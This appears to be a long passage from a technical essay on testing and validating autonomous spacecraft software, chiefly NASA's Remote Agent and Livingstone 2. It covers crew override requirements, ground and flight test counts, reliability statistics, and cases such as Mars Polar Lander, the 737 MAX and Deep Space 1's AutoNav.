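When people are on board, they can intervene without waiting for a signal from Earth. NASA requires that the crew be able to "manually override higher level software control and automation" (NASA-STD-8719.29, requirement 4.4.2). The standard's examples are automated decisions to start an abort or to change the spacecraft's configuration or mode.

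As an exception to the rule, the crew need not have this ability when switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophic event. A landing might be such a case, if the craft would hit the ground before a person could take over the engines. The exception is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the engineers, who have to judge in advance when the software will be safer than the crew.

NASA's companion requirement, 4.4.1, is that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft wherever this is necessary to carry out the mission, prevent a catastrophic event or prevent an abort. The two requirements belong together because the crew needs to see what the software is doing to have a good basis for overriding it.

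NASA also requires a crewed spacecraft to perform the functions that keep its crew alive without help from the crew or the ground, and tells designers to consider what happens if the crew is absent or incapacitated. The software must therefore be able to manage without people, though people must normally be able to overrule it. NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2024) sets out the certification requirements for missions beyond Earth orbit. An earlier revision of that document added two requirements on crew support and clarified the one on autonomy.

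These rules are about crews, but Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing One were uncrewed. For such spacecraft, the equivalent of a crew's override is a stop command from the ground, which involves delays.

### Testing whether people would step in

An injected fault tests only whether the software responds correctly. To test whether operators would notice an incorrect response and stop it in time, testers have to make the software respond wrongly, or appear to, and then watch what the operators do.

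The flight experiments did not test how quickly operators would react to a software deviation during routine operations. The operators knew which faults to expect, had rehearsed them, and saw the software respond much as it had on the ground. They were likely to spot a deviation sooner than they would on an ordinary night shift years into a mission. Guessing reaction times is a poor substitute for testing them, and engineers have seriously misjudged how quickly airline pilots would respond to a fault.

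The deadlock was the closest thing to such a test, though it was accidental, and the halt command worked even though the executive was stuck. But the operators chose to investigate for about nine hours before halting the experiment, so the delay is very little evidence of how fast they could have acted in an emergency.

A better test would borrow the "Antagonist" from the ADAPT testbed, an operator who injects faults in secret. On a spacecraft testbed, the Antagonist could make the autonomous software command a harmful repair, or freeze its plan while leaving its heartbeat signals running. The testers could impose the real signal delay and contact schedule and drop some of the telemetry. They could then record how often ground operators noticed the problem, how long they took to stop the software, and how often they stopped it when nothing was wrong. The last figure is important because operators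 told to look for trouble can do very well on the first two by stopping everything.

Testing the stop command itself is easier, and space agencies have done it in flight. Before Europe's first ATV cargo ship docked with the International Space Station in April 2008, it made practice approaches in which it had to break off and back away on command. The people involved knew the command was coming, so the exercise tested the radio link and the ship's response. Testing whether they would have recognized a bad approach in time would have required staging one without warning them.

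## How many tests were run and what the numbers support

The two flights produced only a few results, so most of the evidence about the Remote Agent came from ground tests. The team ran thousands of these, counting repeats, but very few used equipment that closely resembled the spacecraft.

### Many cheap runs, few accurate ones

Engineers often test ordinary flight software by running every path through the program. Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999), in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, explain that this was not feasible for software that had to handle an immense number of situations. The team tested scenarios instead, but a shortage of accurate testbeds limited how many it could run. On the Hotbench testbed, the team could run only 10 tests in four weeks because many other people needed Hotbench, it was hard to set up correctly, and it could not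 run faster than real time.

The team therefore tried most variations on cheap simulators and saved the accurate testbeds mainly for the scenarios it expected to fly. Bernard and colleagues give these totals for a program that took four half-time engineers six months:

| Platform | Connected to | Speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstations | The team's own simulators | 35 times real time | 269, planner only, repeated for six releases |
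| Babybed and Radbed | The team's own simulators | Babybed 7 times real time, Radbed real time | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | The project's simulators | Real time | 10, run once |
| Hotbench | Spare flight hardware and simulators | Real time | 10, repeated for two releases |
| DS1 Testbed | Spare flight hardware and simulators | Real time | 2, on the final release |

The team made about 3,450 test runs, counting every repeat, but only 32 of them were on the last three platforms. It got access to the two most accurate testbeds in March and April 1999, one or two months before the flight.

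The team justified relying on simulators by arguing that the Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with the flight software on every platform, and that only the realism of the replies improved from one platform to the next. This is a good argument for tests of the software's reasoning, because a diagnosis engine that receives the same commands and readings should reach the same diagnosis on any platform. It is much weaker for errors that depend on timing, such as the deadlock in flight, because processor load and message delays differ between platforms.

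The two main reports on the experiment do not agree on all the counts:

| Item counted | Bernard and colleagues | Nayak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planner tests | 269 on workstations, 54 on Babybed and Radbed | About 200 variations |
| Diagnosis tests | 110 | "Hundreds" |
| Tests on Papabed | 6 in one passage, 10 in another | 6 |
| Problems found | 580 problem reports in two years | More than 800 bugs in six months |

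Part of the last difference may come from what each report counted. Developers fixed many bugs without filing a problem report, and some problem reports were requests or reminders. The other differences are harder to explain, but none is large enough to change the overall conclusion.

### Problem reports and late fixes

Of the 580 problem reports, 233 concerned the planner, 100 the executive and 85 the diagnosis engine. The other 162 covered simulators, communication and the system as a whole. A large total could mean poor software or thorough testing, so the timing of the reports is more informative. In the last four months, very few new reports concerned the diagnosis engine's model or search, but new planner problems were still being reported, and the project as a whole received 91 new reports. Many of these problems appeared because the team had only recently connected the Remote Agent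 to the real flight software.

The board that reviewed late fixes also became stricter, rejecting 10 of the first 46 requests, 2 of the next 10, and 6 of the last 10. Bernard and colleagues describe a steadily rising rejection rate, but this looks more like a late jump.

The board's caution matters for the statistics as well as for safety, because test results strictly apply only to the version tested. Similarly, running the same 269 tests on six releases, as in the first table, is a good way to check that a change has not broken anything, but it does not count as 1,614 different tests of the final program.

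### Why testing pairs of values was not enough

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team chose its planner tests by reducing the planner's inputs to 20 parameters, such as the start time of the plan, the length of a turn and the number of asteroids to photograph. The team picked between 2 and 10 values for each parameter, which allowed about 30 billion combinations, though operating rules excluded some.

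The team used two methods to select a manageable number of tests. One set of 119 tests started from a plan known to work and changed one parameter at a time, which made the cause of a failure easy to find. The other set of 126 used pairwise testing, in which every pair of values from different parameters appears together in at least one test. The number of tests required grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a few hundred tests can cover 80 parameters or more. Another 22 tests covered the planner's interfaces, for a total of 267, although the paper gives 289 elsewhere.

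Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three particular values at once. The planner's trouble with the engine's start-up time, the length of a turn and the time left before the next pictures was a failure of this kind. A simplified version with two values for each parameter needs only four tests to cover every pair:

| Test | Engine start-up | Turn | Next pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quick | Short | Late |
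| 2 | Quick | Long | Soon |
| 3 | Slow | Short | Soon |
| 4 | Slow | Long | Late |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, but no test combines a slow start, a long turn and pictures that are due soon. If the activities fail to fit only in that combination, the planner will pass all four tests and still fail in use.

A larger pairwise set includes many combinations of three values by chance, so it may catch such a failure, but not reliably. In the real case, the parameters were also continuous. An equation relating the three described the values that caused problems, and these could fall between the few that a tester had picked. Even testing every combination of three chosen values might have missed them. Smith and colleagues conclude that testers should use the planner's model to choose values near such boundaries.

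Some values were also wrong from the start. The tests assumed that a turn took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. When the two-day scenario replaced the six-day one, the schedule lost the slack that had let the planner avoid difficult searches. Partly for these reasons, 22 of the 233 planner reports covered problems that surfaced in 1999, outside the formal tests.

Smith and colleagues also counted the bugs each method found. Changing one value at a time found 104, pairwise testing found another 25, and interface tests and ordinary development work found 64 more. The researchers infer that testing combinations of three values would probably add even fewer. This is plausible, but the count isn't enough to confirm it because it leaves out bugs that nobody found, which are likely to include failures that need an unusual combination of values.

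The planner tests stayed close to the goals the team expected to use in flight. Smith and colleagues estimate that a much wider range of goals would take 140 parameters to describe, and that pairwise testing would then need 175 tests with three values per parameter, or 337 with five. Computer time would hardly have been an obstacle. In a typical test cycle of 5.6 work-weeks, running the tests and the automatic checks took about half a day of effort. Updating and debugging the tests took three weeks, mostly because the planner's inputs kept changing, and people then had to work out the cause of each failure.

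### Eighty-eight tests for 172,800 start times

With little time left, the team concentrated on one variation in the two-day scenario, the start time of a new plan. A fault could force the planner to replan at any moment, so the team counted each of the 172,800 seconds in the two days as a possible start time.

The engineers chose the plan's start times using their knowledge of the planner's model rather than at random. They identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change. For example, a plan that starts just before a picture session may need different activities from one that starts just after it. They wrote 88 tests with start times at, near or between these moments, and found two new bugs.

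Going from 172,800 to 88 is a reduction by a factor of about 2,000, or a little over three orders of magnitude, not the more than four that Bernard and colleagues report. The reduction was still large, but it depended on the engineers having found all the important moments. If they overlooked one, the tests before and after it could pass while the planner failed in between.

The team concluded from the results that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of start times, or about 14 minutes of the two days. The team accepted this risk and prepared contingency procedures. Removing more bugs might not have eliminated these failures. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines the reliability of a real-time planning system as the probability that it plans and carries out a response before the deadline. The paper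 points out that even a planner without bugs can miss the deadline, because some searches take too long.

### What a string of successes can establish

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they still had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability". Simple statistics can provide a rough measure for the injected faults under certain conditions.

Suppose that the software handles each fault correctly with probability *c*, and that the outcome of one test does not affect another. The probability of handling *n* faults in a row is then *c*ⁿ. If *c* were so low that *c*ⁿ was less than 5 percent, an unbroken string of successes would be surprising. Setting *c*ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the lowest value of *c* that is still plausible by this standard:

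*c* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is a lower bound with 95 percent confidence. If many testers used the method on different programs, no more than 5 percent of them would get a bound higher than the true value.

The Remote Agent handled all four of its injected faults in flight, so its bound is 0.05^(1/4), or 0.47. The flight results alone cannot rule out a program that mishandles half of all faults, because such a program would still handle all four about 6 percent of the time. The next table shows how slowly the bound rises with more tests, and how long the tests would take at the Hotbench pace of 10 in four weeks.

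| Faults handled without a failure | Lower bound on success probability | Time at the Hotbench pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | Under 2 weeks |
| 15 | 0.82 | 6 weeks |
| 59 | 0.95 | 24 weeks |
| 299 | 0.99 | 120 weeks |
| 2,995 | 0.999 | 23 years |

Showing a success probability of 0.99 would therefore have taken more than two years of Hotbench tests without a single failure. The team could run its entire set of tests on the much faster Babybed and Radbed simulators in about a week. But 299 successes there would show only how well the software handled simulated faults on a simulated spacecraft.

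A single failure lowers the bound considerably. Livingstone 2 diagnosed 14 of its 15 injected faults, if the one it missed on the ground also counts as a miss in orbit. The bound is now the value of *c* at which the probability of 14 or more successes is 5 percent:

15*c*¹⁴(1 − *c*) + *c*¹⁵ = 0.05

The solution is about 0.72, although the observed success rate was 0.93. With 15 out of 15, the bound would have been 0.82.

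The same reasoning applies to the long monitoring runs on Earth Observing One, in which no real faults were seen in 143 days. If real faults occur at random at a constant rate, an average of three in that time, or one every 48 days, would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing none, so the record does not rule out that rate. This limit describes the reliability of the satellite's hardware, not Livingstone 2's ability to diagnose real faults.

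The runs also produced two false alarms in 143 days, an average of one every 71 days. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about one every 23 days. But these figures combine results from different versions of the software, and the team had removed the cause of the first false alarm before the second occurred.

### The condition behind the bounds

All the bounds on fault handling are valid only if testers draw the test faults at random, in the same proportions as real faults occur. Neither team did this. The Remote Agent's engineers picked four faults to demonstrate particular abilities, and the Livingstone 2 team wrote one scenario for each fault mode in its model, however common or rare the fault. The figures of 0.47 and 0.72 therefore show how little a few successes can establish, but they are not estimates of how the software would perform on real faults.

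The deadlock suggests that the ground tests were not a fair sample of flight conditions. Of the roughly 3,450 ground runs, about 1,600 tested only the planner and could not have revealed an error in the executive. If the other 1,800 or so all exercised the faulty code without a deadlock, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a deadlock would be about 1 in 600 per run. Yet one occurred in the first of two runs in space. The team may have been very unlucky, but conditions on the spacecraft probably made the order of events that caused the deadlock more likely than it was on the simulators. In an article by the journalist John McHale, Nicola Muscettola cites the bug as an example of why the team tested the software in flight as well as on the ground.

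Tests must also be independent of each other. Most of the Earth Observing One scenarios used the same command sequence, model and timing settings, so a mistake in any of these could affect many scenarios at once. Repeating a successful scenario adds almost no evidence if the software always gives the same answer to the same readings.

### From the tested faults to all faults

To estimate how well software would handle real faults, engineers have to combine its test results with the frequency of each kind of fault. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe a method that links fault-injection results to the way faults occur. In its simplest form, the calculation divides real faults into classes and adds up the contribution of each:

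*C* = *f*₁*c*₁ + *f*₂*c*₂ + … + *f*ₖ*c*ₖ

Here *C* is the overall coverage, *f* is the share of real faults in a class, and *c* is the coverage for that class. The shares add up to 1.

The fault that Livingstone 2 missed shows how coverage depends on each fault's share of real faults. Suppose the software always diagnoses the other 14 faults and never diagnoses this one. With the same test results, coverage is 14/15, or 0.93, if all 15 are equally common, but only 0.70 if the missed fault makes up 30 percent of real faults.

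Untested classes can lower the figure much further. Suppose that the classes tested on Earth Observing One make up 60 percent of all real faults, and that 0.72 is a valid bound for them. The software may handle some of the other 40 percent well, but the tests provide no evidence of it, so they assure overall coverage of only 0.6 × 0.72, or 0.43. Even perfect results on the tested classes would assure only 0.60.

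More tests of the same kinds of fault therefore soon stop being useful. Raising the bound for the tested classes from 0.72 to 0.99 would take hundreds of tests and raise the assured coverage from 0.43 to 0.59. Testing new classes that account for another 30 percent of real faults, to the same bound of 0.72, would raise the assured coverage to 0.65.

Engineers using the formula can inject rare but dangerous classes of fault more often than they naturally occur, then correct for this when they calculate the total. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) covers how to calculate estimates and confidence limits when testers sample faults from separate classes. The method still requires each class's natural share of faults, and a new spacecraft has no failure history to calculate it from. Records from similar spacecraft could provide estimates,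 but these would add uncertainty.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Some software has to be far more reliable than 0.99. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to confirm such reliability by testing. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Observing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

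Fixing bugs during the tests does not shorten the testing time enough, because the remaining bugs appear less and less often as a program improves. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose probability of failure fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 per input as testers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

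Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how reliable the software is, and updates it with test results. For an assessor who starts with no knowledge, the probability that software will run for a further time *t* after running for a time *t*₀ without failure is

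*R*(*t*) = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

If a failure-free run is the only evidence about a program's reliability, the chance that the program will run as long again without failing is one half. Taken alone, the Remote Agent's six-hour run on 21 May would support even odds of another six hours without a deadlock. Testers would have to run software for a billion hours without a failure to support even odds of a billion more.

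These results have influenced practice. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Fault handling on an uncrewed spacecraft is a less extreme case, because the software only has to respond when a fault occurs. If faults occur once every five years on average, coverage of 0.99 means one mishandled fault in 500 years, and even coverage of 0.43 means one in about nine years. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing becomes practical for systems that receive inputs rarely, provided that each test is quick. For example, a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need 16 days of testing instead of a million years. The Remote Agent met only the first condition,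 rare inputs, because a test on Hotbench took almost three days on average. The argument also does not cover errors such as the deadlock, which can stop the software while the hardware is healthy.

### What other evidence can add

Engineers rarely rely on test counts alone. They may also know that a program uses well-tried parts, that its developers have a good record, or that somebody has proved some of its properties mathematically. A Bayesian assessor can put this evidence into the prior, and a strong prior reduces the number of tests needed.

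Littlewood and Strigini accept the principle but doubt that it can close the gap. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the expected chance of success in the next project is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 0.92 after ten successes. Proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining moderately good evidence of several kinds supports a stronger conclusion than any one kind does, but not a dramatically stronger one. To conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, an assessor would essentially have to believe it before testing began.

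This objection is strongest against a single figure for the reliability of an entire system. Proof can be much more useful for one well-defined property. For example, a model checker found the deadlock that thousands of test runs had missed. Bernard and colleagues recommend formal methods for the general-purpose programs in such a system. These programs stay the same between missions, so several missions can share the cost. A proof that the executive cannot deadlock would not show whether the diagnosis model describes a thruster correctly.

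Recent work has concentrated on how much an assessor can safely claim from incomplete prior evidence. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who can justify only a few broad statements, such as a probability that the failure rate lies within a certain range. Many priors fit these statements. Their method finds the one with the most pessimistic prediction, so the assessor does not have to invent details the evidence does not support.

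This caution requires many more tests. In one example, the assessor wants to be 99 percent sure that the software will handle its next 46 demands (occasions when it has to act). With a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. Replacing that prior with broad statements consistent with it raises the number to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which of three sets of statements is used. At the Hotbench pace, even 39,000 demands would take about 300 years.

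One failure during testing raises the required total from 4,602 to 9,229 demands with the fully specified prior, and to between about 52,000 and 63,000 with the cautious priors. These figures assume that fixing the bug has not made the software any more reliable, which is safer than restarting the count after each fix. If the prior evidence is too weak, no number of later successes will justify the claim.

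Evidence that the software might contain no faults at all can help much more. If an assessor can justify some probability of this before testing, each success raises that probability, and confidence in future operation can approach certainty as successes accumulate. A single failure rules it out, as the deadlock would have done for the Remote Agent as a whole, but an assessor could still make such an argument for a small component backed by a proof. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that claims of very high reliability still need prior evidence strong enough to heavily influence the result, and that engineers have to identify when they can justify it.

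## How injected faults differ from real ones

Even a long run of successful tests is evidence that the software can handle real faults only if the injected faults resemble real ones. On Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing One, the injected faults resembled real ones in that the software received the readings its model associated with a failure. Almost everything else was different, including how the engineers chose the faults.

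### Faults from the designers' own list

On Earth Observing One, the team that wrote the diagnosis model also wrote one scenario for each of its 15 fault modes. Passing such a scenario shows that the software can find a fault the model describes, but not that the model is complete, because a failure nobody thought of has no scenario. Bernard and colleagues describe the Remote Agent's search as complete, meaning that it would find any explanation the model contained, but it couldn't find the right explanation if the model lacked it.

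The fault lists also depended on what the software could represent. Livingstone 2 worked with distinct states such as "open" and "closed", so Hayden and colleagues left out parts that vary continuously, regardless of how often they fail. These were attitude control, the power system and the cooler for the Hyperion instrument. On Deep Space 1, the model included three power buses but gave them no fault modes, because the engineers considered a bus failure too unlikely and too catastrophic to be worth diagnosing.

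Livingstone 2 could identify only faults that appeared abruptly. It could not predict a failure from gradual wear, follow a chain in which one failure causes another, or detect that a loose wire had started working again. It normally kept reporting a fault until someone shut the software down, but it cleared its diagnosis if so many parts failed together that it could find no explanation within its search limits. A massive failure could have left operators with no fault on their display. None of the 15 scenarios tested this, since each imitated a single failure.

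Even a sensible list of injected faults can differ greatly from the faults that actually occur, as the camera on Deep Space 1 shows. The Remote Agent team injected a stuck power switch. According to JPL's *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Reports* (2000), the camera's real problems included stray light reflected from the spacecraft's own surfaces, an ultraviolet channel that never returned usable data, and a detector that hardly responded to dim light. Diagnosing these problems was not part of the Remote Agent's job, so they don't count against it.

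The best reply to this criticism is the "unknown" fault mode, which lets the software report that a part has failed in a way nobody described. Hyperion's electronics, for example, had only two fault modes in the model, one that matched a particular error reading and one that was "unknown". Several of the Earth Observing One scenarios used this safeguard, because the model recorded some sensor failures as unknown faults.

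The safeguard has two limits. The software treats every part as working unless a reading contradicts the model's prediction, and it can only attribute a fault to parts that are in the model. If a cable missing from the model supplies two sensors and breaks, the software would have to report two unknown sensor faults or some other combination of failures, and engineers who trusted the report would first check the wrong parts.

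### Hardware that stays healthy

In the stuck-thruster test on 21 May 1999, the Remote Agent received a false report of a pointing error, diagnosed a stuck valve and switched to another combination of thrusters. No valve was stuck and the spacecraft was not drifting, so the test showed that the software chose the response its designers intended, but not that this response would have stopped a real drift. The false error then disappeared, but this reflected what the testers expected to happen, not the physics of the spacecraft.

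As Bernard and colleagues acknowledge, the diagnosis model could not predict how well the spacecraft would perform with a failed thruster, because it included the direction in which each thruster turned the spacecraft but not the force. Engineers would need a separate analysis to find out whether the remaining thrusters were strong enough, or how much extra fuel they would use.

The cause of a real fault can also do other damage. A power switch may stick because its control circuit has failed or because too much current has welded its contacts together. Bernard and colleagues treat these as a single fault mode because the readings and the recovery are the same. This keeps the model simple, but a current large enough to weld a switch may also have harmed whatever was connected to it. Injecting a false "stuck on" reading does no such damage.

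A real fault may also end in a way that nobody would think to script. When the Deep Space 1 team first tried to thrust with the ion engine, on 10 November 1998, it ran for about four and a half minutes and then went into standby. Attempts to restart it that day failed. JPL believes a piece of contamination had short-circuited two metal grids in the engine. Over the next two weeks, temperature changes altered the grids' spacing, and when the team commanded the engine on again, it worked. The following starts, 34 in all by the end of June 1999, succeeded too.

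The Remote Agent was not running at the time. If it had been, and had treated the engine as it later treated the camera switch, it would have repeated the command several times and then recorded a permanent fault, which would have been wrong within two weeks. Testers could imitate this kind of fault by injecting a false reading and removing it after a long delay, but only if they already knew that a short circuit could clear itself.

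Injected faults test the software's decision, and engineers can test the recovery separately. For instance, they could command the alternative thruster combination on a healthy spacecraft and measure how well the spacecraft points. However, this separate test would not show whether the combination works while the spacecraft is already turning the wrong way.

Blocking the commands to one healthy valve would imitate a real fault more closely than a false sensor reading does. The thruster would actually fail to fire, the spacecraft would drift, and the testers could restore the valve at any time. This would work only for a valve stuck closed, since a valve stuck open wastes fuel that can't be replaced. It would also be riskier, and Deep Space 1's managers had objected even to switching the camera off.

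### A brief signal on Mars Polar Lander

The false values injected on Deep Space 1 were simple terms such as "off", which the software could use directly. Readings from a real failure may be noisy, arrive late or last only an instant. The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999, probably crashed because of a momentary signal.

SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* describes a magnetic sensor on each of the lander's three legs, meant to detect contact with the ground and shut off the descent engines. The sensors could briefly signal contact while the lander was still descending. Engineers had foreseen this danger. According to Hayden and colleagues, the engineers wrote a requirement to ignore the sensors until the lander was less than 40 meters up, but it never reached the people specifying the software. The program therefore had no protection against a momentary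 signal.

Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* puts the likely height of the shutdown at about 130 feet (40 meters) and the crash speed at about 50 miles an hour. An object on Mars falls 40 meters in less than five seconds even from a standstill, so there was almost no time to correct the mistake.

A test with a steady false "touchdown" reading would probably have missed this error, because shutting off the engines is the right response to steady contact near the ground. To catch it, the testers would have had to send the monitor a short pulse at the right point in the descent. They could have done this on the ground, since some engineers already knew that false signals were possible. The difficulty was getting that knowledge to the people who wrote the software and its tests.

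Hayden and colleagues argue that a diagnosis model covering the whole landing could have saved the mission. With it, the software would have detected that the lander could not be both high above the ground and touching it, and would probably have diagnosed a sensor fault. This is plausible, but Livingstone 2, as flown on Earth Observing One, might have missed the fault. It waited after commands before comparing readings with its model, so it could miss a reading that changed and quickly changed back. By the time it made the comparison, another program could have stored the false touchdown.

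The explanation of the crash is an inference. Investigators found compelling evidence for an early shutdown but, as SpaceNews notes, no flight data to confirm it. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) covers the absence of telemetry during the lander's entry, descent and landing.

### Missing alerts on the Boeing 737 MAX

One failed sensor can affect several systems at once, and a test that imitates only one of the effects can mislead engineers about how people will react. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, two of which crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

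The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down if the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the stabilizer, a horizontal surface at the tail. A high reading from either of two angle sensors could activate it. On both accident flights, the left sensor read higher than the right, by about 20 degrees on the first flight and 59 on the second.

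Boeing had assessed the danger of an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reviewed this work, and NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing moved the simulated stabilizer at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have. Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure behind the movement, so the test pilots missed several of the warnings that the accident crews received:

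| What the pilots noticed | Simulator tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilizer control wheel turning by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier forces on the control column | Yes | Yes |
| Nose moving down | Yes | Yes |
| Control column shaking to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alerts that the airspeed readings disagreed | No | Yes |
| Alerts that the altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes |

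Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement, correct it immediately and follow a procedure they had memorized. On that basis it rated the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The real crews reacted differently from one another, and none reacted as Boeing had assumed.

On the flight just before the first accident, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor disagreement and landed safely. They countered several nose-down movements before switching off the electric stabilizer controls, a slower response than Boeing had assumed. The captain then switched the controls on again, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned them off for the rest of the flight. On the next flight, the stabilizer moved the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements.

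The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) quotes Dana Schulze, director of the NTSB's Office of Aviation Safety, as saying the real scenario "never got evaluated in the simulator". According to the NTSB, the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance allowed assumptions about how pilots would respond but gave no clear direction on the effect of several alerts at once. Aerospace America reports that the NTSB recommended tests that account for every alert and indication a failure could produce.

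The Remote Agent's injected faults had a similar gap. A real pointing error could have weakened the radio signal and changed the amount of sunlight on the solar panels. The injected one did neither, because the team altered only monitor values and attitude control kept its true readings. This may not have mattered for the diagnosis engine, which could use only the readings in its model. It mattered more for the rest of the system, because the test could not show how fault protection would react to the other symptoms or whether operators would reach the right conclusion when faced with several alarms.

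### A rehearsal for asteroid Braille

Deep Space 1's navigation program, AutoNav, passed a realistic test in space but failed at the real task 16 days later. AutoNav was separate from the Remote Agent. During an asteroid flyby, it was supposed to find the asteroid in camera images, calculate the spacecraft's position from them and keep the camera on target.

On 13 July 1999, the team rehearsed the flyby with an imaginary asteroid called Spoof. A simulator on the spacecraft generated images of Spoof and passed them to AutoNav. Two course corrections went well, including one that AutoNav had planned itself. AutoNav then tracked Spoof until 30 seconds before closest approach, and JPL says it met all its performance requirements.

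On 29 July, the spacecraft flew past the real asteroid, Braille. The team expected an electronics fault to make the camera's main detector unusable close to the asteroid, so AutoNav switched to a second detector 27 minutes before the flyby. Braille was too faint for AutoNav to find in the second detector's images. About seven minutes later, AutoNav mistook a stray signal, probably from a cosmic ray, for the asteroid and shifted its aim by a quarter of the detector's field of view. The spacecraft did not get the planned close-up pictures.

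The team had greatly overestimated Braille's brightness. Seen from an unfavorable angle, an oblong, rough asteroid can appear up to 60 times fainter than expected. The second detector made this worse because its response dropped sharply in dim light. In an image taken after the flyby, when Braille was easier to see, the detector registered about 10 units of brightness where the team had expected 1,000. AutoNav also could not distinguish a single flash from a signal that appeared in image after image.

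This rehearsal inserted false data much closer to the sensor than the Remote Agent's tests did. It exercised the real spacecraft's image processing, position calculations, course corrections and pointing. However, Spoof was bright enough for AutoNav to track. The rehearsal could not reveal a wrong estimate of Braille's brightness or unexpected detector behavior, because the images did not come from a detector looking at Braille.

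After the flyby, the team gave AutoNav some of the few real images of Braille. It calculated the spacecraft's position accurately from a single image taken with the main detector, and JPL concludes that the flyby would probably have succeeded if AutoNav had used that detector throughout. So the rehearsal had correctly shown only that AutoNav could track an asteroid if it received usable pictures. Injecting data nearer the sensor makes a test more thorough, but the result still depends on whether the invented data are accurate.

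### Faults in the software and its messages

In flight, neither team injected faults into the autonomous software itself or into the paths that carried its messages, where the deadlock, the lost monitor value and the false alarms arose. On the ground, the Remote Agent team did a little of this, such as giving the planner invalid starting conditions and commanding it to stop while it was still planning.

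AutoNav's record shows why such faults deserve more attention. It had three serious software failures in about a month:

- **22 July 1999:** For reasons the team never found, the camera pointed away from Mars during one or more navigation pictures. The unexpected images set off a bug that wrote large blocks of data into a file and filled the storage space. AutoNav could not read the file, so it fell back on data from the day before.
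- **28 July:** About 17 hours before the Braille flyby, a list grew one entry longer than the program allowed. AutoNav wrote outside its own memory and the computer restarted. The team completed in little more than three hours a recovery that normally took a day or two.
- **23 August:** AutoNav took extra pictures of a single asteroid because few others were bright enough. This overran another list and put the spacecraft into safe mode.

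In each case, unusual data exposed an error in a program that had worked before. Hardware and software faults are therefore hard to separate, since a pointing problem or a faint target can crash the program that has to handle it. An injected sensor fault can expose such errors too, but a tidy false value is less likely to do so than the strange data from a real problem.

Engineers can inject the effects of a software fault without knowing its cause. This is useful because they can't inject a fault they don't know about, and would fix one they did. They could discard, delay or reorder messages, or pause one of the program's threads at an awkward moment. For the Remote Agent, testers could have run a scenario repeatedly on the ground and discarded a different monitor message each time. The team already knew that the software was vulnerable to lost messages, and this test would have shown which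 losses were harmful.

Testers can also insert small errors into a program's code to see whether the rest of the system can handle them. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo, Duraes and Madeira, 2013) examines whether such errors resemble real bugs, using more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. The systems' existing tests consistently caught up to 72 percent of the inserted errors. Developers would normally find and remove bugs like these before release, so the errors that were caught do not represent the bugs that remain in finished software well. The researchers recommend filtering them out. By this standard, the deadlock on Deep Space 1 was a good fault to imitate, because it had escaped thousands of ground runs.

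### Whether the software can recognize a test

A test can also mislead if the software behaves differently because it is being tested. The Remote Agent could not do this, since its diagnosis engine treated true and false readings alike and its model had no mode for an injected fault. This is a strength of the flight tests, because the only remaining question about the diagnosis is whether a true failure would have produced the same readings.

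Controllers that learn from data are harder to assess. Nobody writes their rules, and they may rely on any pattern in the training data, including one that exists only because the faults were artificial. If engineers train a controller on simulated failures in which the sensor always reads exactly zero, it might learn to treat an exact zero as a failure and accept every other reading as valid. It would then pass repeated tests with the same kind of injected fault, but could badly misjudge a real sensor that drifts slowly or freezes at its last value. It also has no "unknown" mode unless its designers add one. A fairer test would use types of sensor failure that the engineers had left out of the training data.

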